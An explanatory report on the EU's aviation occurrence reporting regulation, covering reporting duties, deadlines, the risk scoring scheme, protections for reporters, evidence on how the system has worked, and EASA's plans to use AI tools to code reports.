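# EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation occurrence reporting as a template for AI incident reporting

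## The regulation and the path of a report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) is the law under which pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and other aviation staff in the EU report safety events. It also sets out what their employers, the national authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must do with the reports. Under Article 1, the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability.

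The basic unit of the system is the occurrence, which Article 2(7) defines as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so if not corrected. The definition does not require damage or injury, so it covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as well as crashes. The regulation has no separate category for near misses. A crack that a mechanic finds in a hangar can qualify as readily as an engine fire.

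### Why accident investigation was not enough

For most of aviation's history, people learned how to make flying safer chiefly from crashes. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, and regulators and manufacturers changed rules or designs accordingly. As flying became safer, there were fewer accidents to learn from, but some risk remained. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) noted that the rate of fatal accidents in scheduled passenger flights had stayed roughly level for years, and that forecasters expected the number of flights to almost double by 2030. If the rate stayed constant, the number of fatal accidents would roughly double too.

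The remedy also rested on the premise that incidents and deficiencies often precede accidents and reveal the same hazards. The European Union's legislators stated this in recital 5 of the regulation, citing experience but no figures. The whole scheme depends on this premise, because reports of harmless events are worth collecting only if some of those events share their causes with harmful ones.

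### From the 2003 directive to the 2014 regulation

The EU's earlier law on occurrence reporting, *Directive 2003/42/EC* (2003), required each member state to set up a mandatory reporting system, store the reports and exchange them with other states. Its definition of an occurrence left out accidents and serious incidents, though authorities had to store those in the same databases. States could choose whether to set up voluntary reporting as well. In 2007 the Commission added a central database, the European Central Repository, which held about 600,000 occurrences by the end of 2012.

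By then the European Commission had concluded that the directive was not working well enough, for four main reasons:

- States disagreed about which events were reportable, and many staff feared punishment by their employers or prosecution, so reports were missing.
- States entered data in different ways, which left records incomplete and hard to compare.
- Rules on removing identifying details went so far that authorities could not read the actual description of an occurrence.
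- No provision told states what to do with the data once they had it.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) later added, on the third problem, that some states had held data back from the repository because they feared that others would use it to compare safety records for commercial ends. Excessive anonymity and a lack of trust had thus damaged the repository at the same time.

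The Commission considered three reform packages before it published its proposal on 18 December 2012. The lightest relied on small amendments and guidance, and the heaviest would have moved reporting from the member states to EASA. The Commission chose the middle one, a substantial rewrite that kept national systems and added duties to analyse and act. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 3 April 2014, and it has applied since 15 November 2015. Unlike a directive, it binds people and organisations without being transposed into national law. Under the Commission's guidance, reprinted in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), a member state therefore may not even shorten the 72-hour reporting limit to 36 hours.

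In September 2018 the regulation stopped covering occurrences involving drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless someone suffers a fatal or serious injury or a crewed aircraft is involved. If such a drone nearly hits a bystander, for example, the regulation does not apply.

Accident investigation remains separate, under Regulation (EU) No 996/2010. National safety investigation authorities examine accidents and serious incidents, which in aviation law are events that came very close to being accidents. A pilot involved in one must both notify the investigators without delay and file an occurrence report. Investigators have full access to their national occurrence database, partly so they can decide which incidents to investigate, and their findings go into the European Central Repository.

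### Who reports, and what

The first duty falls on individuals. Article 4(6) names seven groups:

- pilots in command, or the next in the chain of command if the pilot cannot report;
- people who design, manufacture, monitor, maintain or modify aircraft and their parts;
- people who sign airworthiness reviews or release aircraft to service after maintenance;
- air traffic service staff who need state authorisation, such as controllers, and flight information officers;
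- staff with a role in an airport's safety management;
- people who install, maintain or inspect air navigation facilities;
- ground handlers, including those who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft.

The events they must report are listed separately in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018, whose annexes are divided by field of work. An airline captain uses Annex I, on the operation of aircraft, and a controller uses Annex III, on air navigation services. A report is therefore mandatory only if the person is listed and the event is on the list for that person's field. Some entries are plain facts, such as any rejected take-off or a bird strike, but others call for judgement. For example, a crew that misreads a cockpit display must report it only if the mistake endangered someone or could have done so. According to the guidance that EASA reprints, a person who did not report an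 event because they saw no danger may not have broken the law. Someone who suspects that an event is reportable but isn't certain should report it.

The guidance uses "aware" in a narrow sense, so a pilot who hears about another crew's trouble over the radio has no duty to report it. If an event involves staff of different organisations, staff from each organisation must report it, but two colleagues who see it together need to file only one report.

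Article 5 obliges every organisation, every member state and EASA to run a voluntary reporting system for people and events outside the mandatory lists, and for anything a reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard. A flight attendant, for example, can choose to report a runway excursion this way. The organisation must analyse a voluntary report like any other, and must pass it to the authority "in a timely manner" if it may involve an actual or potential safety risk. A state may also require organisations to hand over all their voluntary reports.

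The regulation does not cover automatic recordings. Airlines routinely screen flight data for unusual manoeuvres, and other rules may govern that screening, but a log entry becomes an occurrence report only when a person reports it.

### The deadlines

A report is subject to several deadlines, which start running at different moments. Under Article 4(7), a listed person must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. For a pilot, the 72 hours usually start at the event itself, but a pilot who learns of the event only from the airline's flight data has 72 hours from then. For an engineer at a design company, the period starts when a possible unsafe condition is identified.

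The report normally goes to the employer's system, but a person who does not trust that system may report directly to the authority. Once the organisation becomes aware of the occurrence, it has another 72 hours to inform its competent authority. For an airline, this is usually the authority of the state that certified it. For organisations that EASA certifies or approves, it is EASA. The authority can therefore lawfully first learn of an event six days after it happens.

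Individuals may write their reports in any form the employer accepts, but organisations and authorities must keep databases that contain the fields in Annex I of the regulation. Every record needs a headline, a file number and status, a date and place, a class and category of occurrence, a type of event, a narrative and a risk classification. Where an aircraft is involved, the record also includes details such as its registration, operator and phase of flight. Authorities may enter "unknown" when nobody has supplied a fact, though under the annex they should try to avoid doing so. All the databases must work with the same software, ECCAIRS, and the same taxonomy, which comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Without a shared taxonomy, a search across countries would miss events that two authorities had labelled differently.

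Under Article 9(1), the authority must transfer the report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in the national database. The regulation sets no number of days for the entry itself. The Commission's guidance counts the 30 days from receipt in some places and from registration in another. The Commission treats the difference as negligible because compatible software should make entry almost immediate, but this is true only if the authority has no backlog. Read literally, Article 9(1) allows a report to wait in a queue indefinitely, because the 30 days start only when the report is entered.

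Article 13 requires the organisation to analyse the occurrences it collects, singly or in groups, to identify hazards and decide on any corrective or preventive action. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days. The 30 days start when the reporter, who is always a natural person, notifies the occurrence, which is before the organisation tells the authority. Final results are due "in principle" within three months of notification. The guidance interprets "in principle" as allowing some flexibility, because a rushed analysis may miss the root cause. An authority can also ask for the analysis of an occurrence in which the organisation found no risk.

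After analysing an occurrence, the organisation must carry out the action it has chosen, check whether it works, and regularly tell its staff what has followed from their reports. The authority monitors this work, and if it finds the action inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation does more. When someone reports directly to an authority, the authority itself must analyse the event and decide what to do. Follow-up information then goes to the repository within two months of its storage in the national database.

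### Who may read the repository

The public cannot access the repository, but Article 10 gives full online access to EASA, the Commission, and the EU's aviation safety regulators and safety investigation authorities. A national authority can now read a full account of an event in its own airspace that a foreign airline reported elsewhere, which fixes a fault that had severely limited the directive's version. An authority that notices something another state or EASA may need to act on must also forward the information as soon as possible.

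Annex II lists the "interested parties" who have no direct access but may request information: manufacturers, maintenance firms, airlines, air navigation providers, training organisations, foreign authorities, researchers and some others, as well as individual pilots, controllers and engineers. A national point of contact decides on each request, or the Commission does if the applicant is outside the EU. Applicants get only what their stated purpose strictly requires. Data unrelated to their own equipment, operations or field normally comes in aggregated or anonymised form, and individual professionals cannot obtain it at all.

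Everyone who receives the information, including officials, may use it only to maintain or improve aviation safety. The recitals also rule out using it to benchmark safety performance, which addresses the states' earlier fear of being compared. Annex II does not list journalists or members of the public, but each member state must publish a safety review for them at least once a year, with aggregated figures, trends and the action it has taken.

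### Scoring the risk

A database of this size needs a way to separate a bird strike from a near collision. The European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034, scores an occurrence by the accident it might have become rather than by its actual outcome.

An assessor first picks the most likely type of accident, such as an airborne collision or a runway excursion, and estimates how many people it could have killed. The assessor then assigns a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, E for injuries only, and A for events that could not have led to an accident.

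The second step measures how close the accident came. The scheme lists eight barriers, in order, with weights:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems and the response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
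| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (ground damage, excursions and injuries only) | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of the later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers do not count, because the event had already passed them. Halving the sum, which ranges from 0 to 18, and rounding up gives a digit from 0 to 9. A low digit means little remained between the event and the accident.

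The letter and digit together form the score, and a colour code marks it as high, elevated or low risk. Each score also has a numerical value, so that scores from many events can be added up. An X0 is worth 1,000,000, and each extra point on the barrier scale divides the value by ten, so one X1 counts as much as a thousand X4s. The scheme treats barriers the same whether the assessor knows or only assumes they were still in place, so a score based on a report with little detail can look more certain than it is.

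The Commission developed the common scheme by the May 2017 deadline, but the delegated regulation defining it applied only from 1 January 2021. National authorities and EASA have had to use the scheme since 1 January 2023, when Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082 entered into force, more than seven years after the reporting duties began. Organisations may still classify risk by a method of their choice, and the authority then reviews the result and converts it to the common scale.

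### An altitude deviation, day by day

Suppose an airliner with 160 seats has clearance to descend to 8,000 feet. The crew, busy with a late change of runway, lets it sink to 7,500. The first officer notices, the captain climbs back, and no other aircraft is near. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Pilots call this a level bust, and it appears by that name in Annex I of the 2015 list, so the captain must report it. If the controller was also involved and the event falls under Annex III, the controller's organisation receives a separate report.

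The captain files on day 2, the airline informs the national authority on day 4, and the authority enters the report in its database on day 6. The limits then fall as follows:

| Step | Clock starts | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Captain reports to the airline | Crew becomes aware, day 0 | 3 |
| Airline reports to the authority | Airline becomes aware, day 2 | 5 |
| Airline sends preliminary analysis | Captain's notification, day 2 | 32 |
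| Authority sends the report to the repository | Entry in national database, day 6 | 36 |
| Airline sends final analysis | Captain's notification, day 2 | About 93 |

The preliminary analysis is due before the original report has to reach the repository, because the two periods run at the same time. Both analysis deadlines apply only if the airline finds an actual or potential risk. It finds one here because two other crews have passed through the same altitude on the same approach, each time after a late runway change. The airline introduces an extra cross-check of the selected altitude and tracks the number of level busts over the next months to see whether the check helps.

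For the risk score, the authority takes an airborne collision as the likely accident. More than 100 people were at risk, so the letter is X. The crew's own attention stopped the event, which counts 2, and three barriers remained: warning systems (3), late recovery (1) and protections (1). These add up to 7, which converts to 4, so the score is X4, an elevated risk. If the crew had noticed nothing until a last-second evasive turn, everyone would still have landed safely, but only late recovery and protections would have counted, and the score would have been X1, in the high-risk band.

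Once the report is in the repository, it is available for analysis at EU level. Under Article 14, the Commission, EASA and the national authorities work together in a Network of Analysts, which looks for hazards that no single country would see and supports the European plan for aviation safety. If crews from several countries have been descending too far after late runway changes, the pattern should show up in the network's analysis. Article 14 sets no deadline for finding such patterns.

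## How people who report are protected, and where protection ends

The captain in the altitude example gives the airline written evidence of the crew's own mistake by filing a report on day 2. Few people would do this if they would lose their job for it. Just culture is the principle meant to reassure them. Article 2(12) of the regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Reporters' rights come from Articles 15 and 16 rather than from this definition, and the protections in those articles bind different parties.

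### The layers of protection

| Provision | Who must comply | Rule | Do the exceptions in Article 16(10) lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | States, EASA, organisations | Keep reports confidential and use them only for safety, never to attribute blame or liability | No |
| Article 16(2) to (4) | States, EASA, organisations | Restrict access to names inside the organisation and keep them out of official databases | No |
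| Article 16(6) | States | Bring no proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that came to light only through a report | Yes |
| Article 16(7) | Whoever brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings | Do not use the report against the reporter or anyone it mentions | Yes |
| Article 16(9) | Employers and firms that use contractors | Do not disadvantage staff because of what a reporter disclosed | Yes |
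| Article 16(11) | Organisations | Adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives | No |
| Article 16(12) | States | Designate a body to which staff can complain | No |

If a state learns of an infringement from another source, such as a radar recording, it may open proceedings, but Article 16(7) bars it from using the pilot's report against the pilot in a disciplinary or administrative case. States can extend this rule to civil and criminal cases, and can also drop the exceptions.

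The protection extends to people mentioned in a report, such as a first officer named in a captain's report. Under recital 38, however, someone who had their own duty to report the event and intentionally stayed silent should lose this protection. Under recital 41, states should also not prosecute an authority's analyst for a judgement that was reasonable at the time and looks wrong only after an accident.

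These rules still allow safety measures. Under the Commission guidance that EASA reprints, a report may be used to require extra training or even to suspend a licence if safety requires it. A pilot who cannot fly for three months may see little difference between that and a punishment. The distinction depends on the purpose of the measure, but the regulation provides no test for telling a safety measure from a disguised sanction.

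### The exceptions and national criminal law

Article 16(10) removes the protection of paragraphs 6, 7 and 9 in two situations:

- **Wilful misconduct.** The regulation does not define the term.
- **Extreme carelessness.** There must have been a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently required. The conduct must also either cause foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromise the level of aviation safety.

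The final "or" means that a near miss can fall under the second exception. Ordinary negligence does not meet the test, nor does a serious mistake about a risk that was not obvious.

Article 16(6) also applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". According to the guidance, national law prevails where it allows a prosecutor to open a case on the basis of an occurrence report. A reporter who made an honest mistake is therefore protected from an administrative fine by the state, but may not be protected from a criminal charge. Injured passengers can still sue, because recital 43 leaves third parties' civil claims to national law.

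Article 15 remains in force even when an exception applies, so nobody may use a report of wilful misconduct to attribute blame. The guidance resolves part of this difficulty by allowing authorities and employers to use such a report to address the safety risk, so an airline may take the pilot off flying duties. Neither the regulation nor the guidance settles whether the airline may also dismiss the pilot purely as a penalty, using the report as evidence.

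### Whether an organisation gains immunity

An airline that reports its own failings does not gain general immunity. The reporter is always a natural person, and Article 16(9) covers employees and contracted personnel. Article 3 describes these rules as protecting aviation professionals. Under recital 28, the authorities' role should not release organisations from their direct responsibility for safety, and under recital 51, entities that fail to analyse reports or act on them should face penalties.

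A company could argue that Article 16(6) protects it as well as individuals. The article refers to infringements without mentioning who committed them, so read literally, it would also stop a state from fining an airline for an inadvertent breach that the state learned of only through a report. Recital 43 suggests a narrower reading, because its reasons concern individuals who fear incriminating themselves. The guidance also suggests this reading, since it explains the rule in its answers to aviation professionals, while the only assurance in its chapter for organisations is that authorities will protect the information.

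Organisations benefit indirectly from Article 15, which bars authorities from using an organisation's reports to attribute blame or liability to anyone. Authorities can still use the reports for oversight and require further corrective action, which can cost an airline far more than a fine.

### Four test cases

The legislators wrote these rules for cases like that of the captain who reports an accidental 500-foot deviation. The airline may not demote or dismiss the captain because of the report, and the state may not fine anyone for an inadvertent breach that it knows of only from that report. The airline may still require a simulator session. The protection is weaker when the airline has other evidence. Article 16(9) forbids reprisals based on information "supplied by the reporter", so an employer could claim that it acted on the aircraft's recorded flight data instead. Protection then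 depends on the airline's own rules and its agreements with staff.

Suppose a pilot deliberately continues an approach below the permitted height without seeing the runway, lands safely and reports it. Article 16(6) does not protect the pilot, because it covers only unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches. If the conduct amounts to wilful misconduct, the pilot also loses protection from the employer. The pilot must still report the event if it is on the mandatory list. The report would then be evidence of the original breach, but staying silent would be a second one.

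It is harder to judge a pilot who knowingly skips a step that everyone at the base skips because the procedure is unworkable. The act is deliberate, but it may also be consistent with the pilot's training, and the authority badly needs to hear about it. In practice the employer makes the first judgement under its internal rules. The guidance recommends an occurrence review committee to help apply those rules, and some operators already have one.

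Official databases hold "disidentified" reports, which have had names and addresses removed. The regulation uses "anonymisation" for a stricter process that also removes any detail from which a reader could infer who was involved, including the organisation's name. A disidentified report can still show the date, the operator and the aircraft's registration. In a company with two helicopters and three pilots, those details are enough for a colleague to work out who reported.

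The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) confirmed that this problem persisted, especially in smaller organisations. Article 6(2) lets small firms share the handling of reports with similar firms, so a reporter's own manager need not process the report, but the manager can still know who was flying that day. The reporter then relies mainly on the ban on reprisals, which applies whether or not the employer knows who reported.

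Under the guidance, organisations and authorities may not disclose reports to judicial authorities, including prosecutors, even where national law allows the prosecution itself. The main exception applies when safety investigators have opened a formal investigation under Regulation (EU) No 996/2010. A court or another competent national authority may then order disclosure if its benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and to future ones, at home and abroad.

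A prosecutor is therefore more likely to obtain a report about a crash than one about a near miss that nobody investigated. That is defensible, because crash victims have claims of their own. But the guidance is only the Commission's interpretation, and a national court that disagrees can order disclosure anyway. Article 15(4) is meant to prevent such conflicts by requiring safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the continued supply of safety information.

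### The dispute over gross negligence

The argument for protection is that the information exists only because someone chose to report it. If prosecutors and employers can use reports freely, people will write fewer of them, and the authorities will learn neither who made the mistake nor what hazard caused it. The argument for limiting protection is that the public has other interests besides safety. Courts need evidence to establish responsibility, victims want to know what happened, and it is hard to justify shielding a professional from consequences that a careless lorry driver would face.

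The case for protection seems stronger for near misses than for accidents. A near miss usually has no victim, and the state would often not have known about it without the report, so protection often rules out only a prosecution that could not have been brought anyway. After an accident, a prosecutor has other evidence, such as wreckage, recordings and witnesses, but the pilot's report may be the only record of what the pilot believed at the time, and protecting it could keep that evidence out of a prosecution. The regulation's recitals state that punishment reduces reporting but don't measure by how much.

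EU governments disagreed in 2013 about where protection should end, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the Council meeting (Transport, Telecommunications and Energy)* (2013). Some states already gave people who reported complete impunity. Others favoured strong protection for voluntary reports and less for mandatory ones. The Commission wanted the regulation to define gross negligence so that a pilot would face the same standard in every country, and Greece and the Netherlands agreed. Most governments objected that an EU definition might conflict with the differing definitions already in their national laws.

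Several delegations also feared that protecting reporters would indirectly harmonise criminal law. The Council of the European Union's negotiators responded by giving national criminal law precedence over the ban on proceedings and removing the definition. Most delegations supported this compromise, but the Commission replied that it did not protect reporters enough.

The regulation adopted in 2014 combined parts of both sides' positions. It mentions gross negligence only in the definition of just culture and never defines it, but the second exception in Article 16(10) describes much the same conduct at length. The Council's draft of June 2013 would have barred the use of a report against its author in civil proceedings, but the final text lets each state decide.

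This compromise makes it harder for people deciding whether to report to predict the legal consequences. Choi (2025), in *Criminal Liability of Pilots in Aviation Accident Cases*, presents just culture as both a balance and a conflict between safety and transparency, and adds legal certainty as a third consideration, meaning that people should be able to foresee what the law will punish. A pilot who flies through four countries in a day can look up the EU exceptions, but would need to know four criminal codes to be sure of the consequences.

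### How the protections have worked in practice

Article 16(12) lets a reporter who suffers reprisals complain to a national body chosen by the state. Employers may not penalise staff for complaining, and staff may also inform the Commission. The body can review companies' just-culture rules and advise the authorities on remedies or penalties, but the regulation does not give it power to impose them. The guidance encourages states to choose a body independent of those it oversees, but does not require this.

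Using the states' own reports and information from citizens, the European Commission identified 11 member states that had not designated the required body. It sent ten letters of formal notice, which open an infringement procedure, and one reasoned opinion, the last step before it can take a state to court. It closed the reasoned-opinion case after the state showed that it had designated a competent body. The other cases were still pending in November 2020, five years after the regulation began to apply. The Commission also questioned states that had named a body but might not have given it the necessary powers.

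A just-culture body is of little use to people who don't know it exists. When the European Commission asked participants in an industry workshop for its 2021 evaluation, only 4 of 31 knew of one in their country. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but people who attend a workshop on this regulation should know more about it than the average mechanic. The evaluation found signs that companies were adopting internal rules, but its evidence on whether they followed them was inconclusive. Some participants described a few incidents that appeared to directly contradict just culture.

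Only seven states had any arrangement between their safety and judicial authorities. The Commission blamed a lack of resources, a lack of guidance on what an arrangement should contain, and the arrangements being optional. The last explanation is odd, because under Article 15(4) member states "shall ensure" cooperation through them. The lack of guidance was foreseeable, because during the 2013 negotiations Italy had asked the Commission either to provide a format or to drop the paragraph, and Denmark had wanted to delete it. The Commission offered only to share existing examples.

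The European Commission considered confidentiality one of the objectives to which the regulation had contributed most. Human error occasionally let personal data into the European Central Repository, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had used the repository's data for purposes other than safety.

In January 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union also upheld confidentiality against a challenge from the press. The Dutch broadcaster RTL had sought information about the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, which killed 298 people. *CJEU Case C-451/22 / Judgment* (2024), a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, lists media freedom under Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights among the issues. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-451/22* (2024), the court held that the confidentiality of such information is justified and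 proportionate.

That ruling strengthens Article 15 but does not protect a mechanic whose employer retaliates. The states' next reports on how they apply Article 16, which were due on 15 May 2024, should show whether the missing bodies now exist.

### How this differs from whistleblower protection

Directive (EU) 2019/1937 also protects whistleblowers. It covers people who learn through their work of a breach of EU law in certain fields and have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They usually report someone else's wrongdoing so that the law can be enforced. An occurrence report need not allege any breach, is often about the reporter's own mistake, and must not be used to assign blame.

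The whistleblower directive bans retaliation, and if a whistleblower suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer must prove that it had other reasons. Article 16 of the aviation regulation does not shift the burden of proof in this way. However, Article 16(6) was written for people who report their own inadvertent breaches, whereas the directive does not generally excuse whistleblowers for breaches they committed themselves. A whistleblower may also go public under certain conditions, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The aviation guidance prohibits organisations and authorities from sharing occurrence reports with the press.

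Both laws can apply to the same person. A mechanic who reports a crack is filing an occurrence report, but one who reports that a manager has been falsifying inspection records may also be a whistleblower. The directive gives precedence to the sector-specific laws it lists, including Regulation 376/2014, but still applies to matters those laws do not regulate. So if the employer dismisses the mechanic, the directive's rule on the burden of proof may fill the gap in Article 16.

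## What the reporting system has achieved

The regulation can prevent accidents only if staff report events, the reports are usable, and someone uses them to remove hazards. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from the European Commission's 2021 evaluation, which covers 2015 to 2019. EASA has since published figures that update some of this evidence to 2024.

### How the Commission evaluated the regulation

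The consultancy Ramboll carried out the underlying study. The study's main statistical method was an interrupted time series. Ramboll modelled how figures for 2009 to 2015, such as the yearly numbers of reports and accidents, moved with other variables such as air traffic. It then projected those trends to 2019 as if the regulation had never existed, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

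The method is valid only if nothing else changed the figures at the same time. The regulation began to apply across the EU on a single day, so the analysts had no member states without it for comparison. If airlines improved their safety management in those years for other reasons, the estimated effect of the regulation would include the results of those improvements.

The rest of the evidence came mainly from people who work with the regulation:

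| Source | Size | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 99 respondents, of whom 67 finished it | 34 were national authorities; no airport operator or judicial authority replied |
| Interviews | 39 | Small numbers from each part of the industry |
| Workshops | Two with authorities, one with industry | Organisers struggled to recruit large airlines and airports |
| Public consultation | 198 responses | Respondents selected themselves |
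| Cost-benefit questionnaires | 18 | Only 3 came from industry |

National authorities were the largest group in the survey, and many of the questions concerned their own work. The Commission acknowledged this bias and looked at the groups separately where it mattered. Authorities had a more favourable view than companies.

### More reports, from more places

The European Central Repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Its total grew from 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019. The yearly counts come from the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the totals from an EASA data extract, so subtracting one total from another does not give a reliable yearly figure.

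Growing traffic would have produced some of this increase anyway, but reports rose faster than Ramboll had projected. The accident rate fell over the same period, so the increase more likely reflects better reporting than more dangerous flying. Some of the growth may also have come from states that had held data back under the old directive. When such a state starts sharing its records, the repository's count rises even if pilots and mechanics report nothing new.

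The number of events that still go unreported is much harder to estimate. In the survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed that the system collected all occurrences that endangered or could endanger safety, and 41 thought that the reports gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. Companies and industry associations were less confident and said that some events were missing. An independent count, which Ramboll's study did not include, would be better evidence than either opinion. For example, researchers could compare the number of level busts in flight recorder data with the number that crews reported.

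The Commission also could not count voluntary reports. It said most member states do not separate them from mandatory ones in their databases, although the only count it gave was 14 of 39 workshop participants. Some organisations had no voluntary system. People consulted for the evaluation said voluntary reporting was weak, partly because mandatory reports used up the available staff time. This weakness is serious because voluntary reports are the main way to learn of hazards that nobody has thought to put on the mandatory list.

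Reporting has kept growing since. According to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), the repository collected around 690,000 records in 2023 and 2024 together. Aircraft operators filed almost twice as many reports in 2024 as in 2019, and airport operators more than twice as many, but air navigation providers filed 4% fewer. Many of those consulted in 2019 thought the regulation had the most effect in fields without an established reporting system, and the growth at airports fits that view.

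The list of reportable events has also grown, through an amendment to the 2015 list that took effect on 17 August 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1821* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the amendment's recitals, shows that the Commission acted partly in response to its own evaluation, which had identified a need for clarity on drones. The list now has a separate annex for drones that need a certificate or declaration. The amendment also added the same entry for every main field of aviation: "Abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident" (quoted in Papageorgiou, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, 2026). This entry covers malware that makes a system behave abnormally, but not a cyberattack that has no such effect.

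The same recitals show a drawback of strict confidentiality. Some events, such as someone pointing a laser at an aircraft, concern both safety and security. Article 15(2) prevents safety authorities from passing their reports to security authorities, so the Commission decided that these events should be reported separately to both.

### Whether the reports are usable

The European Commission credited the regulation with making reports about 10% more complete. It measured completeness as the average share of reports in which each mandatory field was filled in. Wrong entries count as much as correct ones, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The Commission also found a considerable improvement in quality, but it relied largely on the views of the authorities that handle the data. It also found unmatched duplicates, which can make one event look like two.

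Risk scores are a more demanding test, because an assessor has to understand an event to score it. The EASA review found that only 46% of the records from 2023 and 2024 had a score, although scoring was already mandatory. The field was blank in another 41% and marked "pending" in 13%. The software offers "pending" as a temporary entry for cases where little is known, but one member state accounted for 83,512 of the 87,391 records marked this way. EASA noted that completion had improved in 2024.

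Some of the recorded scores look wrong. About one in five of the scored accidents and serious incidents had a low-risk rating. No rule forbids this, but EASA does not expect such events to rank as low risk. Other scores look too high. 1,360 events recorded as having no effect on safety had a score of X4, the same elevated score as the altitude deviation described earlier.

These gaps matter because EASA compares types of accident by adding up the scores of events. It can't include an event unless the record has both a score and a likely type of accident, and only 28% do. A hazard that is common in a country whose authority leaves these fields blank will therefore look smaller than it is.

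### Automated coding

Staff shortages explain part of the problem. In Powel's 2025 presentation *AI and Data 4 Safety*, EASA's head of safety data management reported that the number of reports in EASA's member states had doubled in eight years, but staffing had not doubled and would not. EASA itself received 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups, from the organisations it oversees. Staff must convert each report into standard codes, pass it to an expert and update the record when more information arrives.

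EASA first used simple methods. Its forms now fill in some details from the reporter's login, and if an operator has only one type of aircraft, the software enters the type automatically. It then began developing three AI tools, with delivery planned during 2025:

- One summarises a report and proposes entries for the mandatory fields.
- Another compares a follow-up with the existing record and suggests changes.
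- The third proposes a risk score.

Staff would still take part but would spend less time on each report. EASA planned to offer the tools to all member states after testing them, which could help fill the empty score fields.

Such a tool should be more consistent than many people who each interpret the codes slightly differently. Powel worries that it might also smooth the data so much that important details disappear. Serious accidents are rare and come from unusual circumstances or unusual combinations of ordinary ones. If a tool coded a thousand level busts correctly but left out the late runway change that some of the crews mentioned, every record would look complete, but the pattern that could have led to a remedy would be lost. People also miss such details, but they tend to miss different ones, whereas a single tool may make the same omission every time.

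The risk increases when several tools are used in sequence. An airline's software may summarise a pilot's account before the authority's software codes the summary. Airlines already use tools like these to meet their reporting duties, so a human analyst may never see the pilot's own words unless someone keeps them with the record. Powel also raised the more radical option of using AI to find themes directly in the written accounts. That might preserve more of the unusual detail and would make fixed categories almost obsolete, but the regulation currently requires authorities to use them.

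### What happens after a report arrives

Follow-up was the weakest part of the system in the 2021 evaluation. At the industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives told the European Commission's evaluators that it was not very clear, or not clear at all, what happened to reports after an authority received them. Some people in the industry believed that nobody analysed their reports and that the data fell into a "black hole". The Commission found that this lack of feedback made people less motivated to report, so weak follow-up may eventually reduce the number of reports.

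The Commission saw no improvement in analysis and follow-up, even though fixing them had been one of the main reasons for replacing the directive. It attributed this more to a lack of staff, money and skills than to the wording of the law. National authorities said that collecting and storing reports takes up most of the time because the rules on those tasks are detailed, while the rules on analysis are general. Ramboll found that the workload, together with uncertainty about what counts as "analysis", had limited the number of corrective actions by member states.

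Companies did somewhat better, though it is unclear how much of this was due to the regulation. Fewer than half of the participants in the industry workshop had taken preventive or corrective action because of an analysis, but almost all used analyses for other purposes, such as training. Most organisations already had to analyse events under earlier safety management rules. Ground handling companies were among those that had to set up analysis for the first time.

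It is also not always clear who should step in when follow-up fails. A state may name up to three authorities to run the process, and the regulation does not explicitly make any of them responsible for overseeing compliance with all of it. Some states chose their accident investigation body, which often lacks the powers of an aviation regulator. The Commission called this lack of clarity the regulation's main deficiency. Since 2018, EASA has inspected how national authorities apply the regulation, but these inspections do not give the authorities any powers they lack.

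The results were better at EU level. Poralla (2026), in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*, describes how EASA uses the repository, along with accident investigators' recommendations, inspection findings and other sources, to identify "safety issues". An issue must affect more than one product, organisation or country, and EASA must be able to do something about it. One example is the increased presence of wildlife at airports during the COVID-19 pandemic. EASA and outside experts rank the issues, assess the most important ones and propose actions, which go into the European Plan for Aviation Safety. Reports can therefore lead to action across Europe, but because EASA draws on so many sources, it is difficult to say which actions depended on the reports.

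### Whether flying became safer

The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, according to the European Commission. This does not show that the regulation caused the fall. The rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were in force at the same time. There is also no comparable group of countries without the regulation to measure the change against.

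The number of accidents is also small. Europe's commercial operators flew roughly 7.7 million flights in 2024, which would produce about ten accidents a year at a rate of 1.3 per million flights. Three more accidents would raise the rate to about 1.7, even if nothing about the reporting system had changed.

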